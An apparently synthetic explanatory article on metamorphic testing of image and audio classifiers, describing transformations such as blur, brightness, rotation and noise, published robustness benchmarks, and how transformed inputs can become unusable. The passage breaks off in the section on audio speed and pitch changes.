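# Metamorphic transformations for testing image, audio and text classifiers, and how often they make inputs unusable

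## How a classifier is tested by changing its inputs

In metamorphic testing, a tester runs a program on two or more related inputs and compares the outputs. The tester needs to know how the outputs should relate, but not the right answer for any single input. Software engineers introduced the method in the late 1990s with examples such as searching a list and finding the shortest path through a network, and they now use it on classifiers too.

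A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns "cat" or "truck". An audio classifier takes a recording and returns the spoken word, and a text classifier takes a film review and returns "positive" or "negative". To test a classifier, a tester can blur the photograph, add noise to the recording or swap a word of the review for a synonym, and check that the class stays the same. This works only if the changed input is still a fair example of its class. If a photograph is so blurred that nobody can tell what it showed, the output doesn't show whether the classifier works correctly, so testers have to find and discard such inputs.

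### The oracle problem

Most current classifiers are neural networks that learn from examples. Developers collect inputs, label each one with its correct class, and adjust the network until its outputs match the labels. They keep some labelled examples out of training as a test set and measure accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the output matches the label. Riccio and Tonella point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) that reading the source code does not reveal how the network will treat a new input. The test set also often leaves out situations that the classifier will meet in use, so testers want more inputs.

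Each new input needs a correct answer to compare the output with. A test oracle is the person or procedure that determines whether an output is correct, and the oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or using one is too expensive. For a photograph, the oracle is usually a person who looks at it and names the class. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) describes the difficulties for a tester who receives a finished image classifier. Any image can be an input, so covering the possibilities by hand would take too long, and the expected output is often unknown or too expensive to produce. The tester also can't report a bug because of one wrong answer, since nobody expects a classifier to be right every time.

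The standard illustration of how metamorphic testing works without an oracle is the sine function, which opens *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016). If a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), few people could say whether that is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the program must return the same value for 12 and for π − 12, apart from rounding. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) works the example in degrees, with a program that returns 0.8415 for an angle of 57.3 and 0.8402 for 180 − 57.3. The tester can tell that at least one output is wrong without knowing the true value of either.

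The same paper reports a small experiment with a faulty sine program. The program gave correct answers for five angles whose sines are well known (0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2), so it would have passed an ordinary test on those angles. The researchers then checked ten relations at each angle, and 25 of the 50 checks failed. The relation sin(x) = sin(π − x) exposed the fault at two of the five angles. Another relation exposed it at all five, and two never did, which is a good reason to test with several relations.

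Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced and named the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. They observed that testers usually set aside a test once the program passes it, although a passed test can still help them find nearby errors. In one of their examples, a program that looks up numbers in a sorted list has a bug that makes it skip an entry. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place, but a tester who then looks up the neighbours, 18 and 40, exposes the bug. Segura and colleagues note that programmers had checked numerical software against identities before 1998. The new method extended this to relations of any type. According to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic Relation Generation*, metamorphic testing is the only new testing method to enter an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard in the past two decades.

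### From sine to photographs

A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's output should change, or stay the same, when someone changes its input in a stated way. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, define it formally as a necessary property of a function f over two or more inputs and their outputs. For a classifier f and a transformation T, such as blur, the usual relation is short:

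if x′ = T(x), then f(x′) = f(x).

Here x is the source input and x′ is the transformed input, also called the follow-up input in software-testing papers. When the outputs don't satisfy the relation, the tester records a violation.

In their 2018 review, Chen and colleagues explain a "necessary property" as a condition that follows logically from the algorithm. The identity sin(x) = sin(π − x) qualifies because it is a theorem, but no theorem guarantees that a cat in a picture is still recognisable after blurring. Some relations for classifiers do have proofs. Dwarakanath and colleagues proved that if a developer reorders the pixels of all training and test images in the same way and retrains a support vector machine (an older type of classifier that learns boundaries between classes), every class and score must stay the same. They planted bugs in two image classifiers, and relations of this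 general sort caught 71 per cent of the bugs. But these relations target programming mistakes, and a network with flawless code can still have learned to depend on sharp edges. To discover that, a tester has to blur some pictures and assume that their correct classes stay the same.

Whether a transformation should preserve the class also depends on the task. Liao (2024), in *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a program that assesses the size of vegetables. Enlarging the vegetable in the picture should change that program's output, whereas a surveillance system should detect the same object at any scale. A tester who expects enlargement to leave the output unchanged in both cases will get false alarms, which are violations caused by a wrong relation or an unusable input rather than by a fault in the classifier.

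### One test, step by step

A single test of an image classifier runs as follows.

1. The tester chooses a source input, for example a photograph from the test set with the label "dog".
2. The tester transforms it, for example with blur, at a chosen severity level. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 types of corruption to labelled photographs at five levels each.
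3. A person, or an automatic filter called a validator, checks that the transformed photograph is usable. If it is not, the tester discards it. The discarded share of all the transformed inputs is the deletion ratio.
4. The tester runs the classifier on the transformed photograph and, if the scoring rule needs it, on the source as well.
5. The tester compares the output with the earlier prediction or with the label, and records a pass or a failure.

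Since one wrong answer proves little, the tester repeats the cycle over many source inputs and reports a rate.

The general recipe for metamorphic testing has no separate third step, but it lets testers attach preconditions to a relation. Conventional programs also often reject invalid inputs themselves. A square-root function, for example, raises an error when it receives a negative number. Riccio and Tonella observe that classifiers, by contrast, accept any array of numbers of the right shape. An animal classifier that receives a picture of a car will return the name of an animal, with no error message or other warning that the input was bad.

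Testers do not always check in this order. Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge only images that had already made the classifier fail. This saves work if the aim is to confirm failures, but any unusable images among the passes remain there.

### Two ways of scoring

The comparison in the last step can take two forms. A tester can check whether the new prediction equals the old one, f(x′) = f(x), which requires no label and so works on unlabelled data. Or the tester can reuse the source's known label y and check whether the new prediction equals it, f(x′) = y. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, call these requirements prediction-preservation and correctness-preservation. Hendrycks and Dietterich express both as average probabilities. Perturbation robustness is the probability that f(ε(x)) = f(x), averaged over small changes ε, and corruption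 robustness is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over corruptions c.

If the classifier was right about the source, then f(x) = y and the two rules always agree. They part when it was wrong from the start. Take a photograph of a wolf for which the classifier returns "husky", and blur it:

| Output for the blurred photograph | Compared with the first prediction, "husky" | Compared with the label, "wolf" |
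|---|---|---|
| husky | pass | failure |
| wolf | violation | pass |
| fox | violation | failure |

In the top row, the blur did no harm, and the classifier fails under the label rule only because it had already misclassified the original image. In the middle row, the blur happened to change a wrong answer to the right one. This counts as a pass under the label rule, but comparing the predictions before and after the blur shows that the output was unstable.

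If a classifier returned "husky" for every photograph, comparing its predictions would never reveal a violation. The label rule would catch such a classifier, but it also counts mistakes that a classifier would make without the transformation. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's measurements, ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, misclassified 23.9 per cent of the clean photographs, so a transformation that altered nothing would still have shown a failure rate of 23.9 per cent. Testers correct for this either by starting only from source inputs that the classifier gets right or by comparing error rates before and after the transformation. Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error rate in one of their measures, and Hu and colleagues require accuracy on the transformed images to be at least as high as on the originals.

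### Unusable inputs

Both rules assume that x′ still belongs to the class of x, a property called label preservation. A transformed input can be unsuitable for testing in three ways.

A transformed input can be malformed, meaning it no longer has the form the task requires. For example, if a tester deletes the word in a one-word message, an empty string remains and there is nothing to classify. A simple program can usually catch such cases.

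A test input can be unrecognisable, meaning that people cannot place it in any of the classes. Riccio and Tonella found examples in the output of Sinvad, a test input generator (a tool that produces inputs meant to make a classifier fail). Sinvad alters the compact code from which a generative network produces a picture, then uses the network to generate a picture from the altered code. Some of its pictures for the class "pizza" looked to people like a jumble of unrelated parts that showed no real object.

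The input's true class can also change. The same tool, set to produce house-number images of the digit 5, made one that people read as a 1. The image is a valid picture of a digit, but a classifier that correctly returns "1" fails the test, while one that wrongly returns "5" passes. A changed class therefore produces false alarms and hides real errors, and the tester cannot tell from the scores which has happened.

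The house number also shows why asking people whether they can recognise a picture is not enough. Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the classifier's task. The false 5 meets that definition, since people confidently call it a 1. To catch it, a tester has to ask people which digit they see and compare the answer with the source's label. The tester could then keep the picture under its new label, but this would require the manual labelling that the method was supposed to avoid.

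Validity also differs from realism. A digitally edited dog can look artificial and still be a valid input for an animal classifier because it is plainly a dog, while a sharp, natural photograph of a car is invalid because it shows no animal. Riccio and Tonella give a practical example with DeepJanus, a generator that redraws digits from their outlines. Its house numbers were black and white and looked very unlike the street photographs in the original collection, but people could often still read them. Realism matters when a tester wants to know how often a failure will occur in use, but a recognisable picture with a known class is enough to decide whether the classifier's answer was wrong.

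### How these tests differ from adversarial attacks

These tests differ from adversarial attacks, in which someone searches for the small change that will confuse one particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich define the usual measure of adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that any added distortion δ can cause while its size stays below a small limit b. Their own benchmark uses corruptions fixed in advance, without reference to the classifier, and averages the results. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) also distinguishes worst-case performance from average performance over a realistic range of changes.

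The border between functional and adversarial testing is not sharp. Liao describes a score called worst-case accuracy, which counts a source input as correct only if the classifier gets every one of its transformed versions right. These versions come from a fixed list, with no search for worse ones. The generators DeepXplore and DLFuzz, by contrast, use information from inside the classifier to guide their changes. Riccio and Tonella consider the output of these generators mainly adversarial and more relevant to security testing than to functional testing.

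Attackers usually keep the distortion almost invisible, so the class of the picture is rarely in doubt. Hu and colleagues argue that tests must include changes that are easy to see, such as frost on a lens or a strong shift in brightness, because these occur on the road. With changes that large, somebody has to check whether the object is still recognisable.

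## Transformations of images

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of whole numbers, one for each pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. A tester can change the numbers in place, as with brightness, or move them elsewhere in the grid, as with rotation. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), in *DeepEvolution*, divide their transformations into these two kinds, which they call pixel-value and affine (geometric). They tuned the range of each transformation by hand so that the image would keep its meaning.

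Many of the published settings come from two studies. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest, a tool for testing networks that steer cars. Spieker and Gotlieb (2019), in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits*, tested a classifier of small photographs.

### Brightness and contrast

To brighten an image, software adds a constant β to every pixel value p, giving p′ = p + β. To raise the contrast, it multiplies every value by a constant α, giving p′ = α·p. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, so the software sets anything above 255 to 255 and anything below 0 to 0. This clipping can permanently destroy detail in the image.

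In a grid of three rows and four columns, the left half shows a dark pattern and the right half shows a faint pattern in a bright area. The tester adds β = 70 and later tries to undo the change by subtracting 70.

| Source | After adding 70 | After clipping | After subtracting 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 190, 200 | 110, 130, 260, 270 | 110, 130, 255, 255 | 40, 60, 185, 185 |
| 60, 40, 215, 190 | 130, 110, 285, 260 | 130, 110, 255, 255 | 60, 40, 185, 185 |
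| 40, 60, 200, 230 | 110, 130, 270, 300 | 110, 130, 255, 255 | 40, 60, 185, 185 |

The left half comes back intact. On the right, clipping has turned four different values into one, so the image no longer shows which pixel held which value.

Tian and colleagues used values of β from 10 to 100. At 100, every pixel that started at 155 or more turns white. A photograph of a street at night loses almost no detail at that setting, but one of a snowy field may lose all of it, so no single value of β is safe for all photographs. The same paper lists a fatal crash in 2016 in which a Tesla's camera failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. If clipping erases the outline of such a truck, a network that misses it in the brightened picture has not made a mistake.

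Increasing contrast clips pixel values even sooner. With a multiplier of α = 1.2, the lowest setting in DeepTest, the values 215 and 230 from the grid become 258 and 276, so both are clipped to 255. With α = 3, the highest setting, every pixel above 85 turns white. A multiplier below 1 brings values closer together until rounding merges them. At α = 0.1, pixel values of 200 and 204 both become 20.

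### Blur, noise and compression

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The small grid of weights is the kernel, and the software slides it across the image:

p′(u, v) = Σ k(i, j) · p(u + i, v + j),

where u and v are the column and row, k(i, j) are the weights, and the weights add up to 1. In the simplest 3 × 3 kernel each weight is 1/9. Suppose the image shows a white line, one pixel wide, on black. Every pixel on the line has three white pixels among the nine in its window, so its value falls from 255 to 85. The pixels on either side also become 85. The thin white line is now a dark grey band three pixels wide, and a second line two pixels away would have merged with it.

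A Gaussian kernel gives nearby pixels more weight than distant ones. Motion blur averages only along a line, which imitates a moving camera. Glass blur shuffles neighbouring pixels to imitate the view through frosted glass.

These transformations all remove fine detail first and leave large shapes visible. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that attributed vision models' sensitivity to blur to their reliance on texture. A violation under mild blur can therefore indicate a real weakness, since people can still recognize the object by its shape. But if two species of bird differ only in their wing markings, blur also removes the detail people need to tell them apart.

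Gaussian noise adds a random number to each pixel, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero whose width sets the severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich include it in ImageNet-C because it appears in photographs taken in low light. Shot noise arises because light comes in separate particles. If a pixel receives N particles on average, the actual count typically differs from N by about √N. That is about 10 per cent for 100 particles and 50 per cent for four, so the noise is proportionally strongest in dark areas. Impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Small objects tend to disappear in noise before large ones, because the eye has fewer pixels to average over.

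JPEG compression saves storage space by discarding detail. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. At low quality, the rounding sets most of the fine patterns to zero, and the picture turns into flat squares with hard edges. All images in ImageNet-C are lightly compressed JPEG files, so its images with added noise also have slight compression damage.

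### Geometric changes

A geometric change moves the pixel at column u and row v to a new place (u′, v′). For the common operations the rule is

u′ = a·u + b·v + s
v′ = c·u + d·v + t.

Programmers write the six numbers as a matrix with two rows, (a, b, s) and (c, d, t).

| Change | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by s columns and t rows | 1, 0, s | 0, 1, t |
| Scaling by factors m and n | m, 0, 0 | 0, n, 0 |
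| Horizontal shear by factor h | 1, h, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Rotation by angle q | cos q, −sin q, 0 | sin q, cos q, 0 |
| Left-right flip of an image w pixels wide | −1, 0, w − 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Upside-down flip of an image z pixels high | 1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, z − 1 |

The rotation matrix rotates the image about the point (0, 0), usually the top left corner. To rotate it about its centre, the software moves the centre to (0, 0), rotates the image, then moves it back. The new positions rarely fall exactly on the pixel grid, so the software estimates pixel values from neighbouring pixels, which blurs the image slightly.

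These operations can change nearly every pixel value and still leave the object easy to recognise. For this reason, *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates natural transformations such as rotation from small distortions, in which pixel values may change only within a strict limit. The total change in pixel values is therefore little guide to whether a rotated image is usable.

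Geometric transformations damage images mostly by moving parts of them out of the frame. Rotating a square image by 45 degrees within a fixed frame cuts off about 17 per cent of the image and leaves four empty corners. Enlarging an image by a factor of 6 in both directions leaves one thirty-sixth of its original area in view, which may show a close-up of a fragment of the object or miss the object entirely.

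The effect of a shift also depends on the size of the image. A shift of ten pixels hardly matters in a photograph a thousand pixels wide. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each digit fits into a 20 × 20 pixel box inside a 28 × 28 pixel image (Wildandyawan and Nishi, 2020, *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring*). Shifting such an image up by ten pixels can cut about six rows off the top of the digit, which can remove the bar of a 7 and make it look like a 1.

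Some geometric changes alter an image's class even though every pixel stays in view. Rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. A horizontal flip turns the letter b into d and a "turn left" sign into "turn right", and a vertical flip turns b into p.

### Fog, rain and snow

A fog transformation blends the image with a pale layer. A simple model is p′ = (1 − r)·p + r·g, where p and p′ are a pixel's brightness before and after, g is the brightness of the fog, and r is its opacity, from 0 to 1. With g = 230 and r = 0.9, pixels of 40 and 60 become 211 and 213. Their difference shrinks from 20 to 2, so a dark car on a grey road almost disappears.

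ImageNet-C imitates the patchiness of real fog by drawing a new random cloud for each image. It also has frost and snow effects. According to *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019), the frost effect overlays part of one of six pictures of real frost, and the snow effect starts from Gaussian noise, which the software transforms and blurs. Tian and colleagues made their rain and fog by combining Adobe Photoshop filters. They concede that the results may not match real weather exactly, since its appearance depends on factors such as the position of the sun and the size of the drops.

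At the same severity level, a weather effect can leave one image usable and another unusable, depending on whether a thick patch of fog or frost happens to cover the object or the background.

### Ranges in published tests

| Transformation | Parameter | Range in published tests | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | added value β | Tian and colleagues: 10 to 100 | bright areas clip to flat white |
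| Contrast | multiplier α | Tian and colleagues: 1.2 to 3.0 | bright areas clip; below 1, values merge |
| Averaging and Gaussian blur | kernel width | Tian and colleagues: 3 to 7 pixels | thin strokes and small objects dissolve |
| Motion blur, noise, JPEG | severity level | Hendrycks and Dietterich: 1 to 5 | smears, grain or blocks hide the object |
| Rotation | angle | Tian and colleagues: 3° to 30°; Spieker and Gotlieb: −90° to 90° | corners leave the frame; symbols change meaning |
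| Translation | shift | Tian and colleagues: 10 to 100 pixels | the object leaves the frame |
| Scaling | factor | Tian and colleagues: 1.5 to 6 | only a fragment stays in view |
| Shear | factor or angle | Tian and colleagues: −1.0 to −0.1; Spieker and Gotlieb: −45° to 45° | the shape distorts; parts leave the frame |
| Flip | none | Spieker and Gotlieb: on or off | letters and signs change meaning |
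| Fog, snow, frost | severity level | Hendrycks and Dietterich: 1 to 5 | the object disappears behind the effect |

These are the ranges that researchers tried, and some extend well past the point where images become unusable. A failure rate is hard to interpret if nobody has checked whether the images are still readable. Wildandyawan and Nishi took ten printed digits and applied every combination of blur in two directions, noise, shear, rotation and erosion (which thins the strokes), at three levels each. Three classifiers misread an average of 23.28 per cent of the resulting 7,290 images. The paper does not report how many of the images people could still read, so an unknown share of these errors may be false alarms.

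### Benchmarks with fixed severity levels

Ready-made collections of corrupted images let researchers compare classifiers on the same damage. ImageNet-C takes its photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression

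Every photograph appears in 75 damaged versions, one for each combination of corruption and severity level. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply four corruptions for development, because a developer who trains on the test corruptions will overestimate how robust the classifier is.

ImageNet-C contains no rotations, shifts or flips. Its companion, ImageNet-P, includes shifts, rotations and changes of scale as sequences of more than 30 frames, each slightly different from the one before. When the images gradually changed in scale, the prediction of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed between neighbouring frames 15.6 per cent of the time. The steps are so small that the object is almost certainly still recognisable.

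To score a classifier on one ImageNet-C corruption, researchers add up its error rates at the five severity levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. AlexNet scores 100 per cent by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7 per cent. Most of this improvement came from ResNet-50's better accuracy on clean images. Corruption raised ResNet-50's error slightly more than AlexNet's, at 105 per cent of AlexNet's increase.

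Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal representation of images, omits level 5, the most severe, because the damage often hides the object. Unusable images also distort the corruption error, and can make a classifier that outperforms AlexNet look closer to it than it is. Suppose one classifier's error rates at levels 1 to 4 add up to 1.2 and AlexNet's to 2.4, a ratio of 50 per cent. If nobody can recognise the level-5 images and both networks get all of them wrong, each sum grows by 1 and the ratio becomes 2.2 to 3.4, or 65 per cent.

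CIFAR-10-C applies the same method to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. An earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reports that robustness on images of this size did not predict robustness on larger ones.

MNIST-C, the version for handwritten digits, uses a single strength for each corruption instead of five levels. Mu and Gilmer started from 31 corruptions, kept 15, and chose strengths that made networks fail while the digits stayed readable, which they checked by eye. A simple network that read 99.22 per cent of the clean digits correctly averaged 91.21 per cent on the corrupted ones. Its accuracy was lowest on shifted digits, at 56.33 per cent, and fell only slightly on brightened ones, to 97.32 per cent. Most of the misread digits were easy for a person to read.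 These failures are therefore better evidence of faults than failures at the top levels of ImageNet-C, although a check by the two researchers is weaker than a test with independent readers.

The corruptions remain in use. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applied brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and Gaussian noise, at three severity levels, to 2,212 synthetic images in a study of systems that find the runway during landing.

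### DeepTest and the steering angle

DeepTest, by Tian and colleagues, tested three networks from a self-driving competition run by the education company Udacity: Rambo (second place), Chauffeur (third) and Epoch (sixth). Each network computes a steering angle from camera images of the road. DeepTest applies nine transformations to these images: brightness, contrast, blur, translation, scaling, shear, rotation, fog and rain.

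Since a driver can steer slightly differently and still be safe, the relation leaves some room. A violation occurs when the squared difference between the network's angle and the human driver's exceeds λ times the network's average squared error on the original images. With λ = 5, DeepTest reported these counts for blur and brightness:

| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
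| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |

The researchers could not treat every violation under rotation as a fault. Rotating a road scene by 30 degrees makes a straight road slant across the picture, which may change the correct steering angle. Nobody can tell the new angle without looking at the picture, so a network that steers differently may be right. To limit such false alarms, they counted violations of the simple transformations only at settings where the network's average squared error stayed within 0.03 of its error on the originals. This filter left 13 rotation cases, all from Epoch.

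The filter can discard real faults. If a network fails on most images at some setting, its average error there rises, and the filter removes the whole setting. The number of reported cases also depends heavily on λ. For the seven simple transformations together, DeepTest reported 23,391 cases at λ = 1, 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. The cases are more useful as images to inspect than as a measure of how often the networks fail.

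The researchers applied no such filter to fog and rain because they assumed that weather should leave the steering angle unchanged. Fog produced 4,448 cases, 4,112 of them from Rambo alone, and rain produced 741. (The paper's text swaps the fog and rain totals, but its tables give these figures.) The researchers then looked through the 6,339 reported cases and judged 130 to be false alarms. These included 27 of the 330 cases from simple transformations, or about 8 per cent, even though those cases had already been filtered.

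### The upside-down flip

Spieker and Gotlieb wanted to find the transformations that expose the most failures without trying all of them on every image. They used a contextual bandit, a program that learns from rewards which option to pick. It chose among seven transformations and received a reward when the classifier changed its answer. For comparison, they applied every transformation to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The classifier classified 96.6 per cent of the unchanged images correctly.

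| Transformation | Average violation rate (%) | Lowest class (%) | Highest class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right flip | 3.07 | ship, 0.90 | dog, 6.80 |
| Blur | 10.46 | ship, 6.00 | frog, 17.70 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 12.13 | airplane, 4.70 | bird, 28.10 |
| Shear by 30° | 30.70 | automobile, 4.99 | truck, 55.24 |
| Inverted colours | 36.33 | airplane, 16.50 | dog, 70.30 |
| Rotation by 30° | 40.43 | cat, 17.70 | deer, 69.00 |
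| Upside-down flip | 51.06 | airplane, 14.90 | horse, 92.40 |

The paper describes these figures in one place as counting images that the classifier got wrong after the change, and in another as counting images whose classification changed. The two measures can differ only on images that the classifier originally got wrong, so they differ by at most 3.4 percentage points. A difference that small is negligible for the upside-down flip but could account for the whole figure for the left-right flip.

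An upside-down horse is still a horse, and people can usually see that, so turning a picture upside down preserves its class in the narrow sense. It is unclear, though, whether a classifier should have to give the same answer. Spieker and Gotlieb point out that the objects in CIFAR-10 have a clear vertical orientation and that a car normally has its wheels on the ground. The classifier had little chance to learn what an upside-down car looks like, and its users may never show it one. The transformation affected airplanes least, which people photograph from many angles.

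Whether a rate of 51 per cent is a fault depends on the classifier's intended use. It is a serious fault in a program that sorts pictures from a drone or a loosely held phone, which should work with any orientation. For a fixed camera at a car park, the same rate mainly confirms that the training pictures were upright, and a tester should leave the relation out. Rotation by small angles is a better test for most purposes. A tilted camera can easily produce a rotation of 10 degrees, which changed the class of more than 10 per cent of the images.

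The bandit cannot make this distinction, because it earns the same reward for any changed answer. It learned to favour the upside-down flip, and accuracy on the images it chose fell to 54.0 per cent, compared with 72.9 per cent for random choices. A search for violations will increasingly select doubtful relations and unusable images unless the tester removes them first.

### Recent results

Newer models still lose accuracy under many of these changes. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of everyday editing, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, and found them generally not robust. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, an older OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions, correctly classified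 55.0 per cent of the ImageNet-C images with altered brightness but only 13.0 per cent of those with Gaussian noise.

The most detailed recent comparison covers models that answer questions about pictures. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 transformations to the images in two sets of multiple-choice questions and tested 11 openly available models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the figures need not hold for the largest current systems. On the more visual set, MMBench, nine of the models answered between 85 and 91 per cent of the questions correctly with clean images. Their average losses varied widely:

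| Transformation | Average loss on MMBench (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |

Strong JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point. The largest loss, up to 34 points, came from a strong resampling operation that the paper calls upsampling. Removing the picture lowered scores by 46.7 points on average. When a transformation lowers scores almost as much as removing the picture does, a tester should ask whether people could still answer from the transformed picture.

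The benchmark keeps the question and the correct answer fixed when it flips a picture or changes its colours. But a left-right flip changes the correct answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inverting the colours changes the answer to a question about colour. Any such questions make the models look worse than they are.

The glass blur result is the most useful one for testers because it shows that stronger damage is not always a better test. The Qwen models lost 7.0 points at the low level, 5.6 at the middle level and 4.1 at the high level, although the picture looks worse at each step. People are also more likely to recognise what the mildly blurred images show. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models, which cut a picture into small patches, are sensitive to changes that rearrange the detail inside a patch.

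## Transformations of sound recordings

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a computer measures that voltage thousands of times a second. Each measurement is called a sample. Google's Speech Commands dataset contains one-second recordings of keywords such as "yes", "stop" and "left". According to *JavaScript Convolutional Neural Networks for Keyword Spotting in the Browser* (2018), each recording has 16,000 samples, stored as 16-bit whole numbers, which run from −32,768 to 32,767. Audio software usually rescales them to lie between −1 and 1. The values stay near 0 in silence, swing widely during loud sounds, and swing quickly during high-pitched ones. A recording can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, which here is 8,000 hertz (Hz, cycles per second).

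Many classifiers receive a spectrogram instead of the samples. Software cuts the recording into short windows and computes how strong each frequency is in each window, which gives a grid of numbers with time along one side and frequency along the other. A mel spectrogram groups the frequencies into bands that are narrow for low sounds and wide for high ones, roughly as human hearing does. Salamon and Bello (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Data Augmentation for Environmental Sound Classification*, trained a network to recognise ten kinds of city sound. They used 128 bands and windows of 23 milliseconds (1,024 samples at 44,100 samples per second), so three seconds of sound become a grid of 128 × 128 numbers.

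The network processes the spectrogram much like an image classifier processes an image, but Salamon and Bello transformed the audio samples before computing the spectrogram. This helps testers because a person can listen to the result and judge whether it is still usable.

### Noise

White noise is a steady hiss, equally strong at all frequencies. Software produces it by adding an independent random number to each sample. To add background noise, it adds the samples of another recording, such as traffic or rain. The usual measure of severity is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB):

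SNR in dB = 10 log10(signal power / noise power).

Power is the average of the squared samples, and its square root is the root-mean-square amplitude. If a speech recording has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, its power is 0.01. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the speech has ten times the power of the noise, so the noise must have a power of 0.001 and an amplitude of √0.001, or about 0.032. At 20 dB the noise amplitude would be 0.01, and at 0 dB it would be 0.1, the same as the speech.

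The formula averages over the whole recording, so the same ratio can describe tests of different difficulty. Adding three seconds of silence to a one-second recording of continuous speech cuts its average power to a quarter. A tester who aims for 10 dB will then add noise with a quarter of the power, so the ratio during the speech will be 16 dB.

Salamon and Bello mixed their recordings by a different formula, z = (1 − w)·x + w·y, where x is the source, y is the background and w is a random weight between 0.1 and 0.5. For two equally loud recordings, this gives source-to-background ratios from about 19 dB down to 0 dB. If the background has twice the amplitude of the source, the lowest ratio is −6 dB. They also made sure the backgrounds contained none of the ten target sounds. Otherwise, a siren mixed with a barking dog would belong to two classes, and a classifier that correctly returned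 "dog bark" would fail the test.

Noise makes a recording unusable when it covers the frequencies and moments that carry the target sound. When Salamon and Bello added noisy copies to the training data, their classifier became less accurate on air conditioners, whose continuous hum is often already in the background. They think the added noise can mask the hum. If a tester adds street noise to such a recording, the air conditioner may no longer be audible.

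### Volume and dynamic range

To change the volume by g decibels, software multiplies every sample by 10^(g/20). A gain of 6 dB roughly doubles the samples and −6 dB roughly halves them. Samples above 1 or below −1 clip, as bright pixels do, and the flattened peaks sound harsh. *SoundVote* (Bedmutha, Kandepuneni and Chhaglani, 2026) avoids clipping by scaling the whole recording down whenever its peak exceeds 1. If the recording already peaked at 1, this scaling cancels any increase in volume, so a test labelled "+6 dB" may give the classifier the original recording.

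Lowering the volume loses detail through rounding, and raising it again does not restore that detail. A cut of 60 dB divides each sample by 1,000. If speech peaks at 3,000 on the 16-bit scale, its loudest samples become 3, and the whole wave has to be described with only seven values, from −3 to 3.

Dynamic range compression reduces the difference between loud and quiet passages. It is unrelated to file compression. With a threshold of −20 dB and a ratio of 4 to 1, a sound 12 dB above the threshold comes out only 3 dB above it. The software then often raises the volume of the whole recording, which makes quiet background sounds more prominent. Words normally remain intelligible, but a classifier that has to tell shouting from ordinary speech loses one of its main clues. In Salamon and Bello's training experiment, compression also lowered accuracy on air conditioner sounds.

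### Speed and pitch

The simplest way to speed up a recording is to play its samples faster. At 1.25 times the speed, a one-second word lasts 0.8 seconds and every frequency rises by 25 per cent, or almost four semitones (a semitone is the step from one piano key to the next). Time stretching changes the duration without changing the pitch. Pitch shifting by n semitones multiplies every frequency by 2^(n/12) and leaves the duration unchanged, so a shift of two semitones raises a voice from 120 Hz to about 135 Hz.

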